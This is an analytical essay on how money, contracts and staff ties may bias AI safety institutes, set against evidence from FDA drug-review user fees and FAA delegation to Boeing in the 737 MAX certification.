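# How funding and staffing affect the independence of AI safety institutes

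## What independence means for an AI evaluator

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain founded the first one in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up something similar. The institutes concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and therefore on the few companies that build it, known as developers or labs. Private groups, including charities and businesses, do the same kind of testing. All of these evaluators need money and people who understand the models, and the companies they test have a great deal of both.

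Regulators of drugs, aircraft and banks have faced that problem for decades. In AI it is only a few years old, and people who argue about it often equate closeness to a company with a finding that favours the company.

### From access to a published finding

An evaluation begins when a developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release. Testers send the model text and read its replies, and sometimes they can also examine its internal workings. They look for dangerous abilities. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists several, including helping with cyber-crime and biological weapons, deceiving human operators, and self-replication. Testers also try to get past the model's safeguards. The institute can share its findings with the developer, its own government and other countries, and it publishes some of them. Ministers said at the outset that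 the British institute would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

Most institutes cannot require a company to share a model. AISI has no legal power to do so, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. The American testing centre, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as of May 2026, also relies on companies' agreement. Every major US lab had joined its voluntary programme by that month, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). In the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 survey, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the exception was the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act.

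In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, and they listed the lack of a statutory power among ten gaps in British AI safety. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that making AISI a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. A law could address both concerns by requiring developers to hand over models without giving the testers power to fine a company or block a release. Until such a law exists, an institute that angers a developer risks losing access to its models, whoever pays the institute's staff.

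### Independent of whom?

An evaluator is independent if it can choose its tests, reach its findings and publish them without fear of losing money, access or careers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) starts from a similar idea and adds two practical conditions: the evaluator must have the means to run and repeat its tests, and it must be able to keep going over time. The paper's working check is whether an evaluator can pick its targets without a provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue from one model release to the next, and attack a model without risking its access.

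Kenya's institute built new test tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 joint exercise, and its staff are listed as co-authors of the report, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled the design of a test were never more than partly independent when somebody else controlled the computers, money and model access. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes control of resources. It is still a useful warning against judging an evaluator's independence by whether its staff are named as authors.

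Independence from developers gets most of the attention, but independence from government matters too. An institute that a legislature funds from general taxation does not rely on developers for its budget, but it does depend on the government of the day, which may want AI investment and prefer reports that attract little attention. The Centre for Future Generations observed that the EU AI Office and Singapore's centre have to weigh safety against promoting innovation and adoption.

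Foreign governments can affect an evaluator's independence as much as its funding and staffing do. In September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The interruption, which AISI's own funding and staffing do not explain, ended after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presented the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work.

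Philanthropic money raises a milder version of the same worry. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot take it back during the grant period, but free credits from a technology provider as only partly so. That seems right while the grant lasts, but an evaluator that needs a renewal has a reason to keep the funder happy. Foundations also have opinions about which AI dangers matter, and they can influence what the field tests by choosing whom to fund, without changing any findings.

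### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer's decisions shift steadily towards the interests of those it oversees. In an article for ProMarket, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives the definition he developed with David Moss of Harvard Business School, in which regulation moves consistently away from the public interest and towards the industry's. A single lenient report would therefore not count as capture. Carpenter concedes that the public interest is hard to define and suggests looking for it in statutes. That is little help in judging AI safety institutes in countries such as Britain, which has no statute on frontier AI.

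An evaluator has one advantage over a rule-maker, which is that its findings can be shown to be factually wrong in a way that a policy cannot. For example, whether a model can break into a certain kind of network is a question of fact.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts an outcome as regulatory capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence produced it. A bad test is therefore not capture if industry had no influence on it, and neither is a lab persuading an institute to fix a faulty method. Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when the regulation does net harm, and weak when it does more good than harm but serves the public less well than it could. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. An institute that toned down some of its reports might well be weakly captured and still worth having if the alternative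 were no outside testing. It would be worse than no testing if its name reassured people about a model they would otherwise have treated with care.

### How money can bias an evaluator

Different people can control different parts of an evaluator's funding. One may set the amount, another may be able to withdraw it, a third may choose which evaluator gets the work, and a fourth may write the conditions.

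Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, shows that a body can be independent in some ways but not others. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years. Meta cannot take that money back if it dislikes a ruling. But the trust needs topping up, and Meta decides by how much, so the board still faces pressure over its next round of funding.

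Who chooses the evaluator may matter more than who pays. A developer that picks its own evaluator can put pressure on it without making threats, because evaluators know the developer can hire a more lenient one next time. Kalkar and colleagues say this gives evaluators an incentive to be lenient to win repeat business. A company can be required to pay without being allowed to choose. For example, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, can order an outside review of a firm, appoint the reviewer itself, and charge the firm for the review. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies would pay into a common fund and a separate administrator would assign the evaluators. They work at evaluation organisations and so might benefit from such a fund, though their reasoning does not depend on that.

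The conditions in an evaluator's contract are easy to overlook because they look administrative. A contract can limit the evaluator to a few days with the model, let the developer withhold details of how it built the model, or require approval before publication. Kalkar and colleagues report that evaluators now working with developers complain of short deadlines and restricted information. An evaluator with four days may honestly report finding no problems because it lacked the time to find them. Free computing credits and early access give the provider influence much as cash does, since the provider can decline to renew them.

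### How staff can bias an evaluator

A tester who used to work at a lab may feel loyal to it, or may be testing something that former colleagues built. A tester who left on bad terms may instead lean towards harshness. A tester who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to worry about how people there will react to a report. Shares are the most concrete tie, because a tester who holds stock may lose money if an alarming finding delays a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies. It proposes remedies from finance, including public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods, during which a person who leaves one side may not join the other. Kalkar and colleagues add recusal (standing aside) for anyone who holds shares in the company under test or whose immediate family does.

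A register of interests does not record friendships or a shared outlook. Kalkar and colleagues draw on research that describes "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and lab employees, who often move in the same circles and think about AI risk in the same way. This is more likely to make evaluators overlook a risk than deliberately favour a lab. If both groups believe that the danger lies in engineered viruses and runaway systems, they will test hard for those and may not notice that nobody has checked how the model treats job applicants.

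### Two predictions about future jobs

The movement of staff between an overseer and the firms it oversees is called the revolving door. The hope of an industry job supports two opposite predictions about how a tester will behave.

One prediction is that testers who may later want a job at a lab will go easy on it. They know the lab will not want to hire someone who embarrassed it, so they let a doubtful result pass or soften a paragraph, even if no one has offered them a job. The rival prediction is that they will work harder, because a future employer cannot see their ability directly and has to judge it by their work. Finding a serious flaw that the lab's own engineers had missed is among the best ways to show that ability. A lab that expects strict testing also has more use for someone who knows how strict testers think.

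The second prediction looks stronger if labs hire for skill and can see good work, and the first if they hire for contacts and goodwill. One think-tank expert told Wei and colleagues that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be sought after for their networks and connections, which gives some support to the first prediction. Both effects could also occur in the same person, who might look for a spectacular flaw that earns a conference talk and drop the tedious follow-up test that nobody outside would miss. Economists have tested the two predictions against each other using staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets.

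### The expertise problem

Hiring nobody from a lab would remove staff ties, but it would exclude most of the people best able to test frontier models, because they are mostly the ones who build them. Developers also pay them far more than governments can. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with lab staff. In a 2024 comparison of institutes, the Centre for Future Generations used years of experience at frontier labs as a measure of how well the British institute was doing, though that experience is also evidence of a possible conflict of interest.

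An institute that avoided the conflict by hiring only outsiders might be no better off. Testers who do not know how to draw out a model's abilities will report fewer of them, and a developer benefits from a reassuring report whether it results from bias or inexperience. For this reason, Wei and colleagues want stronger ethics rules for people leaving government, but say any limit on movement must be weighed against the government's need for top technical people.

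### What would count as evidence of bias

A list of former lab employees on an institute's staff shows that there was an opportunity for bias, but not that any finding changed. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* explains that anyone can observe lobbying, but finding its influence requires estimating what the regulator would have done without it. Research on capture has often fallen short of this. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes several generations of work that showed that agencies' decisions were correlated with outside interests, and scholars still have great difficulty proving capture.

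Judging an AI evaluator's independence means comparing its findings with what a differently funded or staffed evaluator would have found in the same model. The cleanest comparison would give the same model, time and access to several evaluators who differed only in who paid them, with funders assigned at random. Weaker comparisons could follow one evaluator through a change of funder, or compare staff with and without ties to AI labs inside one institute. These can mislead. If managers give the hardest tests to former lab engineers, those engineers may report fewer successful attacks for reasons unrelated to loyalty. If developers choose their testers, strict testers may never see the riskiest models.

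Even a good comparison of published reports would miss tests nobody ran and findings nobody released. The common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would help by setting aside money for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto.

Safeguards don't have to wait for proof that ties to labs change evaluation results. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science, which built in protections against bias because even skilled, well-meaning examiners were subject to it. A recusal rule imposes little burden, so the risk of bias is enough to justify it. More burdensome safeguards, such as barring recent lab staff altogether, need better evidence that the ties change results.

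### What experts feared in 2024

Because they lacked comparisons of that kind, Wei and colleagues interviewed people who had followed AI policy closely. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers, most of them in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which industry can influence policy, asked which mattered most and invited additions. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

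Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions get discussed, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. Ten interviewees raised industry influence over academic research, and nine raised the way companies release or withhold information. The revolving door was not among the six most common answers. Two interviewees did not yet consider it a major issue, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to enforce. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry. Interviewees said less about evaluators, though one remarked that auditors were speaking at the same events as the companies. Most of the 17 did not think that industry had captured American AI policy.

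The study records the worries of informed people at a fairly early stage. Its sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. It deliberately left out ways industry influence might do good. The interviews also covered policy in general, at a time when none of the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so no interviewee could have cited a lenient enforcement decision.

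## The FDA and drug companies' user fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Since 1992, under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies seeking approval have funded a large part of this work through user fees, which are charges for the agency's review of their new drugs. Researchers can study more than thirty years of FDA decisions and check what happened to patients afterwards, whereas the AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had no enforcement decisions to draw on.

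### What companies pay and what they get

Before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, taxpayers alone paid for drug reviews, and the reviews were slow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the average review time in 1992 at more than 29 months and reports that 70% of new medicines were approved abroad before they were approved in the United States. Under the act, the FDA would get fees from drug companies to hire reviewers, and in return companies and patient groups would get quicker decisions.

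Drug companies pay the FDA a fee when they submit an application. For an application with clinical data, the fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004, according to *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005). By fiscal year 2025 it had reached $4.3 million, and there was also an annual programme fee of just over $400,000, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Small firms and makers of drugs for rare diseases can get exemptions.

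Fees of all kinds supply about half of the FDA's budget, and the share is higher for human drugs, at 65% of spending according to an FDA fact sheet from November 2021. By law the fees may not replace appropriations, the money Congress votes from general taxation, but they can still make Congress feel less need to increase that money. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians, argues that this has happened.

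In return for the fees, the FDA accepts target dates for reviewing applications. It aims to review 90% of them on time, which means within six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a real advance on existing treatment, and within 10 months for most others (12 months until 1997). Either an approval or a rejection meets the target, because the FDA promises only to "review and act on" an application, and a letter listing the application's faults counts as acting.

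No law forces the FDA to meet its drug review deadlines, as KFF Health News noted in 2008 in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff if it missed them, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012).

### The renewal every five years

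The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, most recently until 30 September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the drug industry over the fees and a "commitment letter", which sets out what the agency will do in return. The letters cover much more than review dates. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* lists some promises from a recent one, including more than 200 new staff, new kinds of meetings between companies and reviewers, and more use of data from ordinary medical care.

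Patient and consumer groups meet with the FDA separately and much less often. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with everyone else. Those numbers exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the industry talks ran in six parallel groups. In December 2025 the group on post-market safety discussed an industry counterproposal to the commitments the FDA had proposed. That group also negotiated over resources for Sentinel, the FDA's system for spotting harm from drugs already on sale. Drug companies thus have a say in how thoroughly the agency looks for problems with their own products.

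The technical talks for the next renewal ended in May 2026 (American Action Forum, *PDUFA VIII*). The FDA published the draft letter on 14 August and invited comments until 16 October (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). The agreement would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032. Hobbs (*Watchdog Wednesday*, 2026) called it the first deal in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the previous one and to include less hiring. Congress still has to pass a law and decides the final text (Holland & Knight, 2026). After the November midterm elections, a senior FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

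### More reviewers and faster reviews

The act could affect the FDA's judgement in three ways. More reviewers should make reviews faster and better, but deadlines could make reviewers cut corners, and negotiations with industry could lead the agency to adopt rules that suit the companies. A study that only compares drugs from before and after 1992 measures the combined effect of all three.

The evidence on staffing is fairly reassuring. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, and found that reviews got 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of money for staff appeared to affect review times much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. That result concerns only speed, so it can't show whether reviewers paid with industry money made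 the right decisions.

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the act, and much of that to its first five years. Approval times were already falling by about 2% a year before the act passed, so the Chamber of Commerce overstates the programme's effect when it credits it with the whole improvement.

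### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known test of the deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious warning the FDA puts on a label. Few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so the estimates were very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

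FDA officials disputed the data. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency had a group trying to explain a "considerable" difference in the figures. Three FDA staff members, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, challenged the findings in the same journal. Officials also said they had recently allowed managers to miss a deadline if necessary.

Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with new co-authors and more years of data. They first checked whether deadlines had changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the rate at which the FDA approved drugs still waiting. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, that rate was eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak.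 Reviews before the act showed no such peak. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after Congress shortened it to 10. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, accounting for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience with the FDA. Drugs approved in the two months before the FDA's review deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. They also had more safety alerts. The withdrawal estimate is very rough, and its standard error implies a range from about 1.5 to 32.

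The drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from the others from the start. A drug with a worrying side effect, for example, may take longer to review and end up near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching last-minute drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, though they could match only on traits they had recorded. Initial differences between the groups are a less likely explanation because the drugs approved at other times included some that had overrun the deadline, and those were presumably the hardest cases.

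Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected the data and added those variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Two of the three had signed the FDA's 2008 reply, so the criticism comes from people with a stake in the agency's reputation. It still has to be taken seriously, because the sample includes so few withdrawals that a handful of mistakes can change the result. The small number of withdrawals also makes it hard to conclude that the deadlines were harmless.

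Some evidence also indicates which parts of a review suffer. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff described rushing to finish drug labels at the end of the process. Labels tell doctors about doses and dangers, so a hurried label can cause harm even if the FDA was right to approve the drug. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisory committees on drugs with deadlines than on those without.

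### The December rush

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined approvals around dates unrelated to the user-fee act. In the United States, about 15% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly over the year. The December surge was even larger in Europe and Asia. Approvals also clustered before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in Asia.

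The economists knew of no country that formally judged its regulator on output by the end of the calendar year. The FDA reports its approvals by fiscal year, which ends in September, so a formal quota would have produced a rush in that month. They think reviewers simply like to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The result is statistically stronger for Europe than for the United States, where it is on the edge of significance. The difference remained after controlling for the size of the American market, which matters because widely used drugs collect more reports. December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to be timing their applications to get a December decision.

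This evidence is useful because it does not depend on the disputed 2012 dataset. It suggests that an agency whose funding stays the same all year does less careful work when it is trying to finish. It does not compare agencies with and without industry money, since European regulators charge fees too.

### Did faster reviews harm patients?

Several economists asked whether the act as a whole had made drugs less safe. Philipson and colleagues report a comparison that Berndt and others published in 2005. About 2% to 3% of new drugs left the market for safety reasons both before and after the act, and the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The economists acknowledged that their test had little power to detect a change. If 3% of 300 drugs leave the market, for example, moving two of those nine drugs from one period to the other could alter the result.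 Several drugs could have been counted in either period, depending on which date is used for the start of the act's effects.

Philipson and colleagues also tried to weigh the benefits of faster approval against the harm. They estimated that faster approval was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. They derived the first figure from sales data, not from a count of patients who lived longer. They estimated that earlier access was worth $18 billion to $31 billion to companies and patients, then divided by $100,000 for each year of life. They also considered a value of $300,000 per year, which reduces the gain to between 60,000 and 103,000 years.

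The estimate of harm was based on deaths reported to the FDA. It is too high in one respect, because the economists assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody and that a slower FDA would have rejected all of them. But it leaves out unreported deaths and any extra harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Faster approval probably did more good than harm, though the margin is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The research team also had ties to both the FDA and the industry. Philipson had been on leave to the agency as an adviser for part of the work, and one co-author worked for the drug company Biogen Idec.

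Two 2008 studies used reports of adverse events, which are far more common than withdrawals, and reached opposite conclusions. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety*, found no association between review time and serious adverse events after controlling for other factors. Mary Olson, in *The Risk We Bear*, found that faster reviews were associated with more serious reactions. AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from the US health research agency, reports a similar link and adds that the risk must be weighed against a drug's benefits.

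Grabowski and Wang's choice of controls may explain part of the disagreement. They controlled for whether a drug carried a black-box warning and for how soon it reached the American market after its launch elsewhere. Both could be results of a fast review, so controlling for them may remove some of the harm they were trying to measure. Carpenter's group treats a later black-box warning as a sign that reviewers had missed something, and the purpose of the act was to get drugs to Americans sooner. The Chamber of Commerce says about 70% of new medicines now win approval in the United States first, which means Americans are often the first large group of patients to take them.

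The studies also compare different groups. Berndt's team compared the years before the act with the years after it, when medicine, drug types and side-effect reporting were changing too. Carpenter's comparison of last-minute drugs with others avoids much of that problem, but it can't measure any effect that the act had on all drugs equally. Isolating the act's effect would require a group of similar drugs that the FDA reviewed in the same years without fees or deadlines, and no study had one. Drugs from fee-exempt companies can't serve as that group, because the same fee-funded staff review them.

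### What industry gains from the negotiations

A comparison between last-minute drugs and others would not show whether companies had used the renewals to lower the FDA's standards for all drugs. In a 2022 article in *Medical Care*, Aaron Mitchell, Niti Trivedi and Peter Bach reviewed the act and its renewals for changes other than the fees. They concluded that these changes had generally favoured industry, by lowering the standards for approval, shortening reviews and giving companies more involvement in the FDA's decisions.

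The 1997 renewal law confirmed that the FDA could approve a drug based on one good trial plus supporting evidence, where it had usually expected two trials. The 2012 law created the "breakthrough therapy" label, which speeds up work on drugs with promising early results. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than one in five new approvals since then had used that label. From 1980 to 2022, more than half of approved products had used at least one special designation or fast route.

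Regulatory capture does not explain all of this. Patient groups also campaigned for faster access, and Congress can add whatever it likes to a law that has to pass. The 2007 renewal gave the FDA new powers to order safety studies and label changes after a drug was on sale. Mitchell and his co-authors can show which way the rules moved, but they cannot show what Congress would have done without the fees.

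People who know the system well disagree about the fees' overall effect. In an investigation by the watchdog group POGO, Michael Carome of the consumer organisation Public Citizen said the fees had tilted the FDA towards protecting industry's interests. David Kessler, the former FDA commissioner who helped set them up, thought the agency was stronger for having them but warned that "subtle biases" could creep in. Both could be right, since a better-staffed agency may catch more dangerous drugs while also coming to see its work from the companies' point of view.

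Critics would worry less about the negotiations if outsiders could follow them properly. At the last meeting for patient and consumer groups, participants asked whether the FDA would publish its recommended changes to the law as well as the commitment letter. The FDA's minutes record only that it agreed to consider the request.

### Where FDA reviewers go next

An individual reviewer gains little from the agency's fee income but could gain a great deal from a job at a drug company. In a 2016 *BMJ* paper, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* that, of 16 medical examiners who had worked on 28 successful drug applications and then left the agency, 11 were employed by or consulting for companies they had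 recently regulated.

These are large shares of small groups, and neither count shows that anyone made a biased decision. Doctors who specialise in testing cancer drugs have few possible employers, and many would probably end up in industry wherever they started. Piller began with approved drugs, so the figures can't show whether reviewers who rejected drugs got the same job offers. The number of moves would also be the same if companies preferred to hire reviewers who find real flaws.

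A proper test would compare the decisions of reviewers who later joined industry with those of colleagues who stayed, on drugs of similar quality. It would also check whether reviewers' judgement changed shortly before they left. This is difficult because reviewers work in teams and supervisors make the final decision. Information on rejected drugs is also incomplete, which is one reason Carpenter and colleagues left them out of their analysis. Until somebody does this work, we can infer little from the moves about how many FDA decisions they have changed.

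### Is the fee or the deadline to blame?

The studies that compared drugs approved just before a deadline with other drugs looked only at drugs reviewed while the agency depended on fees. If the fee by itself made reviewers lenient, it should have done so in month four as much as in month six, and in March as much as in December. Where researchers have found extra harm, deadline pressure is therefore a more likely cause than the source of the money. The evidence for that harm is moderately good but not settled, because the 2012 data are disputed. The fee may also have lowered standards for all drugs, which these studies could not have detected.

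The FDA accepted review deadlines to get the user fees, and the risk of losing that money made the deadlines hard to ignore. A levy that every firm owed by law, with no promise of faster reviews and no regular renegotiation, would remove much of that pressure even though industry would still be paying.

Politicians can also rush reviews for their own reasons. Under a pilot scheme called the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, the FDA promises to review some drugs in one to two months. In comments on the scheme, Public Citizen called such timelines "unnecessarily and dangerously short" and objected to the role of political appointees in choosing and reviewing the drugs. Funding those reviews from general taxation would not give the reviewers more time.

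### Testing an AI model in a fixed number of days

The same reasoning applies to an AI evaluator that gets a fixed number of days to test a model before its release, and to the proposed 30-day review of AI models. Public funding would protect the evaluator from a developer's threat to stop paying, but not from running out of time.

Most AI safety institutes are in a weaker position than the FDA in one respect, because they cannot hold up a release. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so a company that is slow to answer questions delays its own product. An AI developer that is slow to provide access or information can still release on schedule, and the testers have less time to work. Since the institutes also don't have to approve anything, rushed testers would be more likely to leave work undone than to make a wrong decision. They might skip a second attempt at getting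 past a safeguard, or leave an odd result unexplained.

An evaluator can limit the damage from deadlines by publishing how long it had and which planned tests it did not finish. It also needs a way to ask for more time when it finds something serious. The draft commitment letter for 2028 to 2032 would let the FDA extend a review deadline once at its own discretion, and agreements between institutes and developers could include a similar clause. Funders should avoid rewarding an institute for the share of tests it completes on time, since that would give it the same incentive as the FDA to meet deadlines, even without industry money.

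AI institutes could also measure the effect of deadlines far better than drug researchers have. They could randomly assign testers to two teams, give one team five days with a model and the other twenty, and compare what they find. If the longer test regularly turned up serious problems that the shorter one missed, that would be a strong argument for more time. Institutes can't predict the result from the FDA figures, because FDA reviewers have six to ten months and a full file of trial results, while an AI tester may have a few days and whatever information the developer chooses to share.

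## The FAA and Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

FDA reviewers work for the government, even though drug companies pay for much of their work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an airliner's design before it can enter service in the United States, lets the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking, a practice called delegation. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Congressional investigators then obtained Boeing's internal emails and meeting notes, which show in unusual detail how employees behave when they check their employer's product.

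### How delegation works

Federal law lets the FAA authorise qualified people outside the agency to carry out checks on its behalf. For large manufacturers it does this through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which it created in 2005 and had fully in place by 2009. The FAA authorises the company, which sets up a unit of employees to do the delegated work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) puts Boeing's unit at about 1,500 members. Boeing chose, supervised and paid them.

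A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the safety rules, and then someone acting for the FAA has to confirm that it does. A unit member can do this after inspections and tests. The FAA is supposed to review the unit's work according to risk before approving the whole design. It is also supposed to delegate only well-understood or low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own engineers.

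Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Many also worked for manufacturers, but each had an FAA contact who oversaw their work. The ODA programme let experienced companies appoint unit members with little FAA involvement. At Boeing, managers and advisers now stood between the unit members and the FAA's experts, partly to reduce how many questions those experts had to answer. An international team of regulators that reviewed the MAX's approval found that unit members could contact the FAA's Boeing office only for technical help with an agreed way of showing compliance.

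### Why the FAA relies on manufacturers

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and aviation regulators in other countries do the same. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and the people who best understand a new system usually work for the company that designed it. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. That figure includes both minor and critical items, so it does not show how much of the most important work the FAA kept.

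The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 staff to oversee the 1,500 unit members. The international team counted 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The engineers had to do certification work as well as oversight. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no sound way to decide how many people it needed to oversee delegated work, and that its inspections often found paperwork errors instead of safety problems.

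Unions representing FAA staff objected in February 2017, a month before the agency approved the MAX. They argued that a company under heavy financial pressure would sometimes misjudge its own designs, and that audits months or years later would probably miss the mistakes. The unions had jobs to protect, but their prediction was specific and proved correct.

### How Boeing described MCAS

The MAX was an update of a 1960s design. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it handle differently from earlier 737s in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air. In both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could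 not regain control.

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013 a Boeing employee wrote in a meeting summary that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The team decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to "speed trim", an existing feature. A unit member, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed to the plan.

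Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system and that calling it part of speed trim was technically accurate. But different FAA offices received different information, and none had all of it. The international team thought that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for a special paper on it, and that the paper would probably have shown that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls, though this is easier to conclude in hindsight. The MAX's approval involved 88 of these papers, none about MCAS.

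In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) cites an earlier inspector general finding that Boeing had not submitted documents to the FAA on the changes to MCAS.

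### The decisions the FAA gave up

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 tasks in approving the MAX. By November 2016, four months before the approval, it had delegated 79 of 91.

Two of the later handovers involved MCAS. In 2015 the FAA had decided to keep control of a safety analysis of the movable tail surface that MCAS operated. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a second analysis, of the automatic flight controls, because it needed corrections, but authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA had correctly decided that its own staff should approve both documents, then gave up control of them near the end of the certification process.

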